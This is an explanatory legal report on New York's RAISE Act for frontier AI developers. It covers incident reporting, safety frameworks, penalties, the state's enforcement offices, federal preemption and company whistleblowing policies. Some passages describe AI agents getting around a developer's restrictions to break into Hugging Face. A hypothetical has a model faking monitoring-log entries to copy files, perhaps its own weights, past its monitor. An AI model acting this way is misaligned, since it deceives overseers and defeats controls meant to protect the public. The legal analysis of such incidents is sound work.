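- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

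Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft under this act unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe. The broader June 2025 bill would have required reports of stolen weights, and of models acting on their own, whenever the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

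It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year, if the act had been in force in July 2026. Nobody has reported an injury or damage close to $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but James would have to show that they deceived OpenAI and did not merely exploit gaps in its defences. OpenAI could not easily rely on the exception for evaluations, because it had designed the test to measure hacking, not to make agents subvert its own controls. The attack is also good evidence of increased catastrophic risk, because hundreds of agents carried it out without human direction and the definition includes unsupervised cyberattacks.

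### Who has to do what

The duties fall into two groups. Every frontier developer has a few, and large frontier developers have those and several more.

| Duty | Who it binds | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must include more | Before or at release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
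| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the company's own safety framework | Large frontier developers | At all times |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
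| Send the state summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Register by filing a disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Every two years, and sooner if the details change or the model's ownership passes to someone else |
| Pay a share of the state's costs | Large frontier developers | When the state charges them |

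A smaller frontier developer's transparency report can contain little more than the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers have to publish a report only if they release the model, and letting outsiders try it mainly for testing does not count as a release.

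The safety framework must describe in detail how the company handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law then requires it to follow them, so a company that commits to little has fewer obligations it could violate.

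Several press accounts misdescribe the risk assessments. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) and FingerLakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reported that large developers must file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks, and Spangler wrote much the same. All three were covering the governor's announcement of 21 September, which probably explains the shared wording. Under the act, a company sends a summary, not the assessment itself, covering only risks from its internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a company can propose another reasonable schedule in writing, which the state's AI office, DIGIT, can accept. A worker whose company has sent nothing for five months would therefore need to check whether it has agreed a different timetable before calling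 this a violation.

The act also uses "assessments" to mean the shares of the system's running costs that large developers pay. The governor's announcement did not give the amounts, FingerLakes1.com reported.

### What a violation costs

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on how severe it is. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that her new ASSET Unit will lead this work. She can seek these penalties if a large frontier developer:

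- fails to publish or send a required document that meets the act's standards
- makes a forbidden false or misleading statement
- fails to report an incident as required
- fails to follow its own framework.

After a hearing, DIGIT can itself charge a large developer a smaller penalty of $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it.

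The main penalties apply only to large frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) points out, but the act sets no specific penalty if they don't. If a company repeatedly failed to report, James might use Section 63(12) against it, because the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place. A judge could then order the company to comply. No court has yet considered whether Section 63(12) can be used this way, and the company would argue that the legislature chose to penalise only large developers.

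If James proves that a large developer missed the deadline for reporting an incident and later misled the public about how it had managed the risk, the most she could win under the act is $4 million: $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for the second. For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, that is 0.8% of annual revenue, or about three days' worth. It is a much smaller share for the biggest companies. The technology news site The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, which is about $4 million every 53 minutes.

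If James found twenty unreported incidents and a court treated each as a separate violation, the penalties could total $58 million, which is still only about thirteen hours of OpenAI's revenue. The act doesn't define a separate violation, but it sets a daily charge only for missing disclosure statements, which suggests that a report filed ten days late is one violation, not ten. A public finding that a company lied about a catastrophic risk may cost it more than the penalties, since investors and customers could use the same evidence in lawsuits under other laws.

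### What employees know that the state doesn't

In the amended act's findings, the legislature wrote that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient". The act now requires information, but most of it comes from the companies themselves, and there is no provision for on-site inspections or compulsory audits. A proposed successor would require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Until something like that becomes law, James will often need an employee to tell her that a document is false or missing.

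The act requires large companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A framework might say that nobody may copy the weights of an unreleased model without a second person's approval. The public could read that rule on the company's website, but only the security staff would know that a manager had switched off the approval system because it was slowing down research. The access log would prove the breach by showing that people had copied weights with no approval recorded. From January 2027, an engineer at a large company who reports badly protected weights could therefore point to a violation if the company has promised better protection than it provides. If the framework promised very little, she could still argue that it wasn't detailed enough to comply with the act, but James would find that case much harder.

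Employees can reveal what a company left out of its transparency report. Suppose a large developer reports in a summary that, in its tests, a new model gave no significant help with making biological weapons. The testing team knows that the company ran the test three times and published only the mildest result. The records of the other two runs would show that the summary was misleading. James would also want the email that delivered those results to whoever wrote the summary, because the act excuses a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That excuse would be very hard to believe if the email arrived a week before publication.

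Companies may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An employee who knows that a redaction hides an embarrassing test result and not a trade secret can therefore tell James's office which page to request, without copying it herself and risking a lawsuit from her employer.

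The public will have the least information about incident reporting. The reports that companies file are exempt from the Freedom of Information Law, and DIGIT's annual reports, which begin in 2028, will contain only anonymised and combined information about incidents. An outsider who sees no report of an incident can't tell whether there was no incident, the company reported one confidentially, or the company illegally failed to report one, but employees may know. The best evidence is usually the company's internal record of the incident, because it shows who learned what and when.

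An employee who reports an incident through DIGIT's public channel must give the date, explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, describe it briefly and say whether it involved internal use of a model. The exemption from the Freedom of Information Law seems to cover these reports too, since its wording isn't limited to companies. A report from the public does not by itself establish that a company has violated the act.

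### When the 72 hours begin

A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. Because the second trigger depends on the facts the company knows, the company can't postpone its report by giving the incident a harmless name.

Suppose a large developer uses its newest model to write code internally. At 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer finds false entries in the log that the company uses to monitor the model. Her manager classifies this as a minor logging fault, which is a sensible guess at that point. At 4 pm on Wednesday 3 March, a researcher posts an analysis in the team's chat channel showing that the model wrote the false entries itself, and only when it was about to copy files that the monitoring system would have stopped it from copying. The fault stays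 classified as minor until 15 March, when a review committee decides that it was a critical safety incident. The company reports it the next day.

The company will argue that the reporting period began on 15 March, when the committee decided, and that it reported two days before the deadline. James will argue that the period began with the researcher's analysis on 3 March. The report would then have been due at 4 pm on Saturday 6 March, because the deadline is set in hours with no exception for weekends. That would make it ten days late. Her case for 1 March would be weaker, since a few false entries could easily be a software bug.

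The company could also argue that it didn't know what the researcher knew until someone in charge found out. The act doesn't address this, but courts usually treat what employees learn in doing their jobs as known to their employer, and this researcher's job was to study the model's behaviour. The company's stronger argument is that the analysis showed deception but not a materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether that succeeds may depend on which files the model was copying. Copying its own weights to an outside server would be far more alarming than copying a list of test questions.

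An employee on the team could settle much of this. She would know that the researcher posted his analysis on 3 March, whether the manager read it, and whether anyone proposed changing the label. The timestamped chat message and incident record would be the central documents. A message in which the manager wrote "if we call this critical we have to report it" would be even better evidence, though the company could violate the deadline without that motive.

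The same report would have been on time in California, where SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. Even counting from 3 March, the company would have had until 18 March. A company that builds its procedures around California's deadline could therefore miss New York's.

### Complaints about conduct before January 2027

A worker who answered James's alert in September 2026 was describing conduct that the RAISE Act did not yet cover. New York courts presume that a new law applies only to later conduct unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise. In *Regina Metropolitan* (2020), the state's highest court refused to apply parts of a new rent law to overcharges from before its enactment. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has no clause applying it to earlier conduct, and courts are especially reluctant to punish people under a law that did not apply when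 they acted. If a company skipped a promised safety test in August 2026, released the model and never skipped a test again, James almost certainly can't seek RAISE Act penalties for that.

California might be able to act on the same complaint, because SB 53 was already in force that August. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. If the company had promised the test in its published framework, skipping it may have violated California law. James's office could pass the complaint to California's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. She could also use the complaint in her own fraud case under Section 63(12) if the company had told customers that it ran the test.

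The September complaint is more useful if the conduct continues into January. A company still ignoring its framework on Monday 4 January 2027 is violating the RAISE Act, no matter when it started. Investigators will already know from the complaint which team to ask about and which records to demand. The complaint may also help show that managers had known of the problem for months, which would weaken any claim of good faith and support a larger penalty.

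The act less clearly covers statements published before January 2027. It forbids a company to "make" a false statement, and a company that published one in October 2026 could argue that it made the statement then, even if the page is still online in January. James could reply that the act requires large developers to have a framework on their websites from 1 January, so a company that relies on an old page to meet that duty is making the statement again. Her argument seems stronger for the framework than for an old blog post.

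Incidents that straddle the start date raise a similar question. Suppose a model deceives its developer in November 2026, but the developer doesn't understand what happened until February 2027. The developer would then have learned the facts that start the 72-hour clock after the law took effect. Courts don't usually treat a law as retroactive merely because it depends on an earlier event, so the company would be wise to report the incident. If it had understood everything in November, the 72 hours would have ended before the duty to report existed.

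A September complaint could therefore also lead to an incident report. If a worker told James's office about an incident that the company's managers had overlooked, investigators could describe it to the company in January. The company would then know the facts, and the reporting deadline might start to run. But telling the company could also reveal that someone had complained, and perhaps who, so investigators would have to weigh the report they might obtain against the risk to their source.

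A worker who filed in September has good reason to write to the office again in January to say whether the practice has continued, because the new message can describe a suspected violation of a law that will then be in force. Describing such a violation also strengthens her claim to the federal immunity if she needs to include a trade secret.

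## Who oversees AI in New York, and the federal challenge

An employee's complaint will go to James, whom New Yorkers elect directly, while her employer's incident report will go to DIGIT, part of the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints. The RAISE Act largely leaves the two offices to decide what information they share with each other. The Trump administration would prefer that states not have such laws.

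### DIGIT and the register of developers

The Department of Financial Services is an unusual place for an AI office because it mainly supervises banks and insurers. But it has required those companies to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so its staff are used to handling urgent reports from reluctant companies.

On 21 September Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director. Spangler describes him as a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in Santa Barbara, California, and who teaches at Fordham Law School. His background is well suited to deciding what companies must file and whether they have filed it. Judging whether a model's deception has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe takes different expertise, which DIGIT will need to hire or borrow.

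DIGIT opened registration on 10 November through a website called the RAISE Portal, Bot Mutiny reported. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. According to the act's text, published by the New York State Senate, the statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company need only list owners of at least half.

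The statement is useful to whistleblowers mainly because DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed. If an employee knows that her company exceeds the revenue and computing-power thresholds, and its name is still missing from the list in late January, she has probably found a violation without opening a confidential file. The statement itself contains nothing about how dangerous a model is.

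DIGIT has broad power to make rules under the amended act. It can require more information from companies, such as follow-up reports after an incident, and it can let them meet the reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Its enforcement powers cover little more than registration and unpaid costs, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department as having "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority."

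### The attorney general's ASSET Unit

James announced the ASSET Unit two months after the alert. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit, which is part of James's office. The unit will enforce the RAISE Act, develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office, according to StateScoop.

The unit also covers consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, and it will help enforce laws on harmful intimate images and on chatbots. One of these laws requires companies that offer AI companions to look for signs that a user is suicidal and refer that user to a crisis service. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, James can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, so a company that ignored this law for 67 days could owe more than the maximum for a first RAISE Act violation. BKReader's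 *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reported in early November that Hochul had also signed laws against unrestricted use of chatbots by children. The unit will enforce additional protections of this kind from June 2027, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*.

StateScoop gives no headcount or budget for the unit, and these will largely determine how much attention frontier developers receive. A small team could easily spend most of its time on scams, with good reason, since one scam can produce hundreds of complaints from people who have lost money. A misleading summary of a biological weapons test may produce only one complaint, from an employee who is afraid to give her name, and investigators may need weeks of expert help to understand it.

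### No duty to share a tip

Companies' incident reports go to DIGIT, which must review them. DIGIT "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general, "as appropriate", and may weigh the risks to trade secrets and security in deciding. The act doesn't require DIGIT to send any reports and sets no deadline for deciding. Whistleblower complaints made through the portal go to James's office, and the act doesn't require her to pass them to DIGIT.

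This could hide a violation from both offices. In the earlier example of the model that wrote false log entries, a researcher posted his analysis on 3 March, and the company reported the incident to DIGIT on 16 March, saying it had identified the incident the day before. Suppose an employee had told James's office about the analysis on 10 March. DIGIT would have a report that appeared to be on time. James's investigators would know about the analysis, but not what the company had told DIGIT. They could show that the report was late only by comparing the employee's tip with the company's report.

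Phillips could ask Gilman whether the company had reported anything, and the offices may already have agreed to share such information, though neither Spangler nor StateScoop mentions an agreement. DIGIT could also adopt a rule requiring it to forward every incident report to James's office. This would be sensible because DIGIT will be the first to see the date a company says it learned of an incident, but only James can sue if that date is false.

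There is a better case for leaving James free to withhold tips. DIGIT will be in regular contact with the companies it registers, and each extra official who reads a complaint makes a leak a little more likely. A duty to share every complaint might discourage the workers the alert was meant to reach.

An employee who has seen a critical safety incident can report it to both offices. DIGIT's public channel is for incidents only, so she should send evidence of a false statement or a broken safety framework to James. If she uses both, she should tell each office about the other report. Otherwise, investigators may mistake two accounts from one person for independent confirmation.

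### James's earlier actions on AI

The alert was a new kind of action for James, who had been active on AI for at least two years. In 2024, after a symposium with academics, officials and people from the industry, her office published a report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The report covered the technology's benefits and risks such as misinformation, bias and loss of privacy.

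State attorneys general then began writing to companies together. One letter urged AI platforms to prevent inappropriate conversations with children, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*. James led a coalition that wrote to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because its chatbot Grok was producing images of people without their consent. Urban Mag's *New York AG Letitia James-Led Bipartisan Coalition Presses xAI Over Grok Safeguards* reports that she and 34 other attorneys general asked how xAI would stop this, remove the existing images and suspend the users responsible.

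The letters about Grok and children concerned products already in use. Anyone with an account could see what Grok produced, so the attorneys general did not need a whistleblower. The alert was about development, which they cannot see.

James has also defended states' power to regulate AI. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws as part of a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Kelley Drye mentions that state attorneys general worked against it, and StateScoop reports that James joined a bipartisan coalition opposing similar federal legislation.

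A week after the alert, she and 25 other attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists their demands, which went well beyond consumer protection and included federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, and international cooperation to prevent "harmful superintelligence". The coalition also insisted that Congress leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the new federal ones.

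### The proposed RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October, before the RAISE Act had taken effect, Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger successor. The new bill, S10731, would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, according to StateScoop. A research company with almost no revenue could therefore face the full set of duties, from which the current act would exempt it.

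The bill would add four main powers and duties:

- State-licensed examiners, independent of the companies, would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments.
- Companies would report every three months on how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use models to speed up the development of new ones. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or its ability to automate research.
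- DIGIT could limit the computing power that a developer uses for training or automated research when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.
- The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activity, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York.

The last two would change what a whistleblower can achieve. Under the current act, James can intervene if a company misreports a danger or breaks its own safety framework, but she can't stop the company from creating the danger. Under the new bill, a researcher who shared Coxon's fears could report a reckless but lawful training run, and the state might be able to stop it.

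Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners were among the most important provisions. He pointed out that outside researchers had limited access and only a few days to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Examiners with enough time and expertise would make the state less dependent on whistleblowers. They might still miss a test result that nobody showed them, so a tip about where to look would still help. Their usefulness would also depend heavily on whether companies could choose and pay their own examiners, as they do their financial auditors.

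Snyder said that much of what regulators know now comes from companies' voluntary disclosures or from employees, who sometimes harm their careers by raising concerns. Yet StateScoop's account of the bill mentions no new protection for those employees, so the bill may not restore the section on retaliation that the legislature removed from the original act in June 2025.

The bill has little chance of becoming law in this form soon. New York's legislature normally finishes its regular session in June, and its two-year term ends on 31 December 2026. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one in January under a new number. Gounardes also introduced a narrower bill in May, which concerns outside verifiers and would have DIGIT update its rules as scientific understanding of catastrophic risk changes.

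Hochul's position also matters, because she had the original act weakened. At the September news conference she said that the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which suggests that she may now accept stricter rules. Limits on computing power would be much harder for her to accept. They would also invite a lawsuit, because New York would be restricting how much computing a California company could do in, for example, a Texas data centre.

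### The executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't stop states from enforcing their AI laws, although StateScoop describes this one as "banning" them from doing so. Overriding state law with federal law, known as preemption, requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. A court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution.

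The order instead told federal agencies to look for ways to oppose state AI laws. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court. It directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also asked for a proposal that Congress could enact. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in December 2025 that the order also gave the FTC a role and suggested several ways to challenge laws like the RAISE Act.

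As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued New York over the act. The administration has concentrated on other states. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration published a proposal in July that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", although Colorado had already repealed the law. In August the Justice Department supported xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

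Both disputes are about what AI systems produce or decide. The RAISE Act does not address a model's political views or ban any kind of image, so the federal government would need other arguments against it. It could argue that the act unconstitutionally burdens commerce between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, upholding a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

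A better argument may be that the act compels companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. An AI company could argue that its safety framework also expresses opinions on a controversial subject. New York would reply that the framework describes the company's own procedures and that governments have long required businesses to disclose facts about their products. That reply seems stronger, but courts have not settled how broadly it applies. The act's severability clause is meant to keep the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one section.

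### The argument about a patchwork

The White House's main argument is practical. An official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation" and the country's ability to lead in AI. The official also said that the most restrictive states should not set national policy. Trump has also warned that excessive regulation would benefit China.

The official has a point, because a company that trains one model for the whole country can't easily make it safer in New York than in Ohio, so a strict state can in effect set the rules for everyone. Differences between state laws also cost companies money, even when the laws have the same aim. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's, and each state has its own forms and officials.

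For frontier developers, however, the patchwork of state laws was still small in 2026. Hochul and the legislature rewrote the RAISE Act largely to match California's law. The two laws' requirements do not contradict each other, and a company that meets New York's deadline will normally meet California's too. The patchwork argument would be much stronger if twenty states adopted incompatible safety tests, or if New York began limiting computing power.

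State officials reply that federal inaction forced them to act. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". An attorney general quoted by Kelley Drye said that "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place". Gounardes and Bores argued in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025) that the planned order would let technology billionaires make huge profits without regard for the risks to people's safety.

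The two sides are closer on national standards than this language suggests. The 26 attorneys general asked for federal testing standards and a uniform response to incidents, which would reduce the patchwork. They disagree with the White House about whether states should be allowed to go beyond a federal law. If they weren't allowed to, New Yorkers would lose little under a strong federal law, but if Congress passed a weak one or none, they would lose the only rules that apply to some of these dangers.

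### Preemption proposals in Congress

At least two of the drafts that circulated in Congress in 2026 would override state laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. A coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it, and it was still a discussion draft in mid-November.

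Three days before New York's alert, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a stricter draft from Senate negotiators. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. New York would lose the RAISE Act in exchange for federal powers that the act lacks. This would be a much better trade than the executive order offered, if the federal government used those powers.

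In November, three House members released an outline for a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

None of these was law in early December 2026, and the current Congress ends on 3 January. Unless a court intervenes, the RAISE Act will almost certainly take effect on 1 January with no federal law displacing it.

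### What would survive preemption

The RAISE Act is the only law James's office cited in the alert that is specifically about AI. The table shows what would probably happen if Congress adopted the June draft's ban on state laws that target the development of AI models.

| Law | Probable result |
|---|---|
| RAISE Act | New York could not enforce it for three years, and DIGIT would lose most of its work |
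| SHIELD Act | Survives, because it protects private information in any industry |
| Section 63(12) | Survives for fraud and for violations of other laws, but James could no longer base a case on a RAISE Act violation |
| Section 349 | Survives for deception; a claim that a company trained or tested a model unfairly is more exposed |
| CFAA | Unaffected, because it is federal law |
| Section 740 | Survives, because it protects workers in every industry |

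Laws about companion chatbots might also survive, since they regulate a product people use, not the development of a model. New York could then have plenty of authority over finished products but much less over development, the stage the alert emphasised.

The result would depend heavily on Congress's wording. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court stopped state attorneys general from using ordinary consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, because Congress had barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI could similarly limit James's general powers, even against a company that lied outright about a safety test. The June draft uses the much narrower word "targeting", and a fraud law that applies equally to all businesses does not target AI.

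James might also be able to enforce safety rules in a new federal law, because Section 63(12) lets her sue over repeated violations of federal law. But if Congress gave a federal agency sole responsibility for enforcement, she could lose such a case the same way she lost her retaliation claims against Amazon. This is why the attorneys general asked to keep their own laws and to have the power to enforce federal protections.

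Preemption would also affect workers whose jobs Section 740 still protected. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. From January, an engineer who sends James a confidential test result can say that her company has broken its own safety framework, which the RAISE Act makes illegal. If Congress displaced the act without imposing a similar duty, she would have to point to another violation, such as fraud, or leave the test result out of her report.

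## What AI companies need to do

The alert gives AI companies no new duties. But if a company is already breaking the law, the alert makes it more likely that someone will report it.

A company can't count on silence once a whole team knows about a problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten employees know that their company misdescribed a safety test, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If the alert doubles each person's chance, that rises to about 34%.

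### Legal duties and legal advice

Employment lawyers usually recommend more than the law requires. A company can legally ignore the extra advice, but that may make a later case harder to defend.

| Task | What the law requires | What lawyers advise |
|---|---|---|
| Find which workers and activities New York law reaches | No formal inventory, but overlooking a duty is no excuse | List everyone who works in New York, including contractors and remote staff, the products New Yorkers use, and any private information about them |
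| Remove contract terms that could deter reports to government | Do not impede reports to the SEC about securities violations; under SB 53, frontier developers may not use contracts to prevent protected reports | Say in every agreement that nothing in it restricts reports to any government agency, and tell former employees the same |
| Post whistleblower notices | Section 740 requires a notice where employees and job applicants will see it, and New York employers must also make such notices available online or by email; SB 53 requires its own notice to covered employees | Send the notices to contractors too |
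| Train managers | Section 740 requires no training | Train everyone who supervises technical staff, and repeat it before a layoff |
| Set up an internal channel | SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous one; Section 740 requires none | Record every concern, give it to an investigator from outside the team, and send a dated answer |
| Preserve documents | Keep relevant records once a lawsuit or investigation is reasonably foreseeable | Stop automatic deletion the same day, in writing |
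| Check public safety statements | Do not deceive customers or investors; from January the RAISE Act adds specific bans for frontier developers | Have someone who can see the raw test results approve each claim |

Troublesome contract terms often don't mention regulators. A ban on giving confidential information to "any third party" appears to cover the attorney general's office unless the contract says otherwise. Exit agreements need particular care. In 2023 the New York hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million to settle SEC charges, partly because it had made some departing employees declare that they had filed no complaints with any government agency. The SEC's rule concerns reports to the SEC, so it wouldn't cover every complaint to James, but one clear sentence in the contract can permit both.

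Managers need training because an employee's complaint often begins as an ordinary conversation. If an engineer mentions over lunch that nobody ran a test, she may have given her employer the warning that Section 740 usually requires before she goes to the state. Her manager should write down what she said, pass it on that day even if he doesn't know whether she is right, and avoid asking whom else she has told.

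A good internal channel gives a company a chance to fix problems before an agency hears of them. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign post on the forum LessWrong, cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of the recipients of its whistleblower awards had first raised the matter internally. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites a finding that in more than nine out of ten corporate retaliation cases under the federal laws, the whistleblower had reported internally. This suggests that companies should watch most closely how they treat people who have complained only to a manager, though it doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier, because most people report internally first.

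The alert probably doesn't by itself require anyone to preserve documents, since it named no company. A letter from an attorney general does, and a detailed internal complaint about lawbreaking may. AI companies can easily fail to preserve evidence because much of it disappears by default. Chat messages may expire, and transcripts of AI agents' work take up so much storage that engineers routinely delete them. In 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Google had failed to preserve chats for an antitrust case because it left it to employees to turn off a setting that deleted messages after 24 hours. Destroying evidence to keep it out of an expected official proceeding is much worse, and in New York it is a felony.

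Checking public statements is probably the most useful task on the list, though it is tedious. A company that says "We test every model for cyber risk before release" needs a dated test record for every model, including small updates. If a record is missing, the company should correct the statement and run the test.

### What the leading developers promise

OpenAI has published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has published one that covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Its policies on other misconduct were not public when AIWI reviewed the published one. Google and Meta had published only fragments of their policies by mid-2026, but they described more of their rules in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks.

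| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the policy | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators | Employees and the extended workforce | Employees and others under an unpublished policy |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, orally or in writing | Yes, through the outside provider NAVEX | No clear promise of anonymous two-way contact | Promised in rules on AI risks that Meta was still writing |
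| Who handles reports | Compliance, HR or security staff for misconduct; compliance staff and subject experts for AI safety | The Responsible Scaling Officer, in the first version | A designated recipient; few public details | For AI risks, an internal governance body and two senior AI executives |
| Reports to government expressly allowed | Yes, without telling OpenAI first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but said its employees could approach government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Section 740 protects a much wider range of reports.

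OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, sets the clearest deadlines. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check on the worker 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. The policy names California's attorney general, but not New York's, as a possible recipient of reports, although its general wording covers any state agency with authority to receive them.

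OpenAI treats AI safety concerns differently. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which the policy says is not a formal investigation. This is reasonable because safety researchers often disagree in good faith, and a compliance officer can't settle whether a model is too dangerous to release. But the team could close a concern after confirming that senior executives knew about the danger and accepted it. An employee who still thinks the danger is serious would then have a stronger argument for going straight to the state, under Section 740's exception for cases where supervisors already know and won't act.

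The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, drawn mainly from international whistleblowing standards and an EU directive. The points fall under five headings: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The top three companies scored zero for oversight of the system, which includes measuring whether it works, training staff and having an outsider certify it. None of the nine companies in the index promised to watch for retaliation for a full year after an investigation.

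The small gaps between the top three mean very little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, but according to OpenAI's policy, the company can communicate with users of its Integrity Line while preserving their anonymity. Changing that zero to a ten would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. The institute also gives no points where it has no information, so its scoring penalises secrecy as well as bad rules.

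AIWI also reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy against the EU directive and the best-practice principles of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, then discussed its findings with OpenAI's leaders. It judged that the 2026 version significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The new policy still doesn't promise monthly updates during an investigation, which SB 53 requires, or describe a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable unless a statute backs it. However, OpenAI opens its anonymous channel to everyone, not only to the safety staff whom SB 53 protects.

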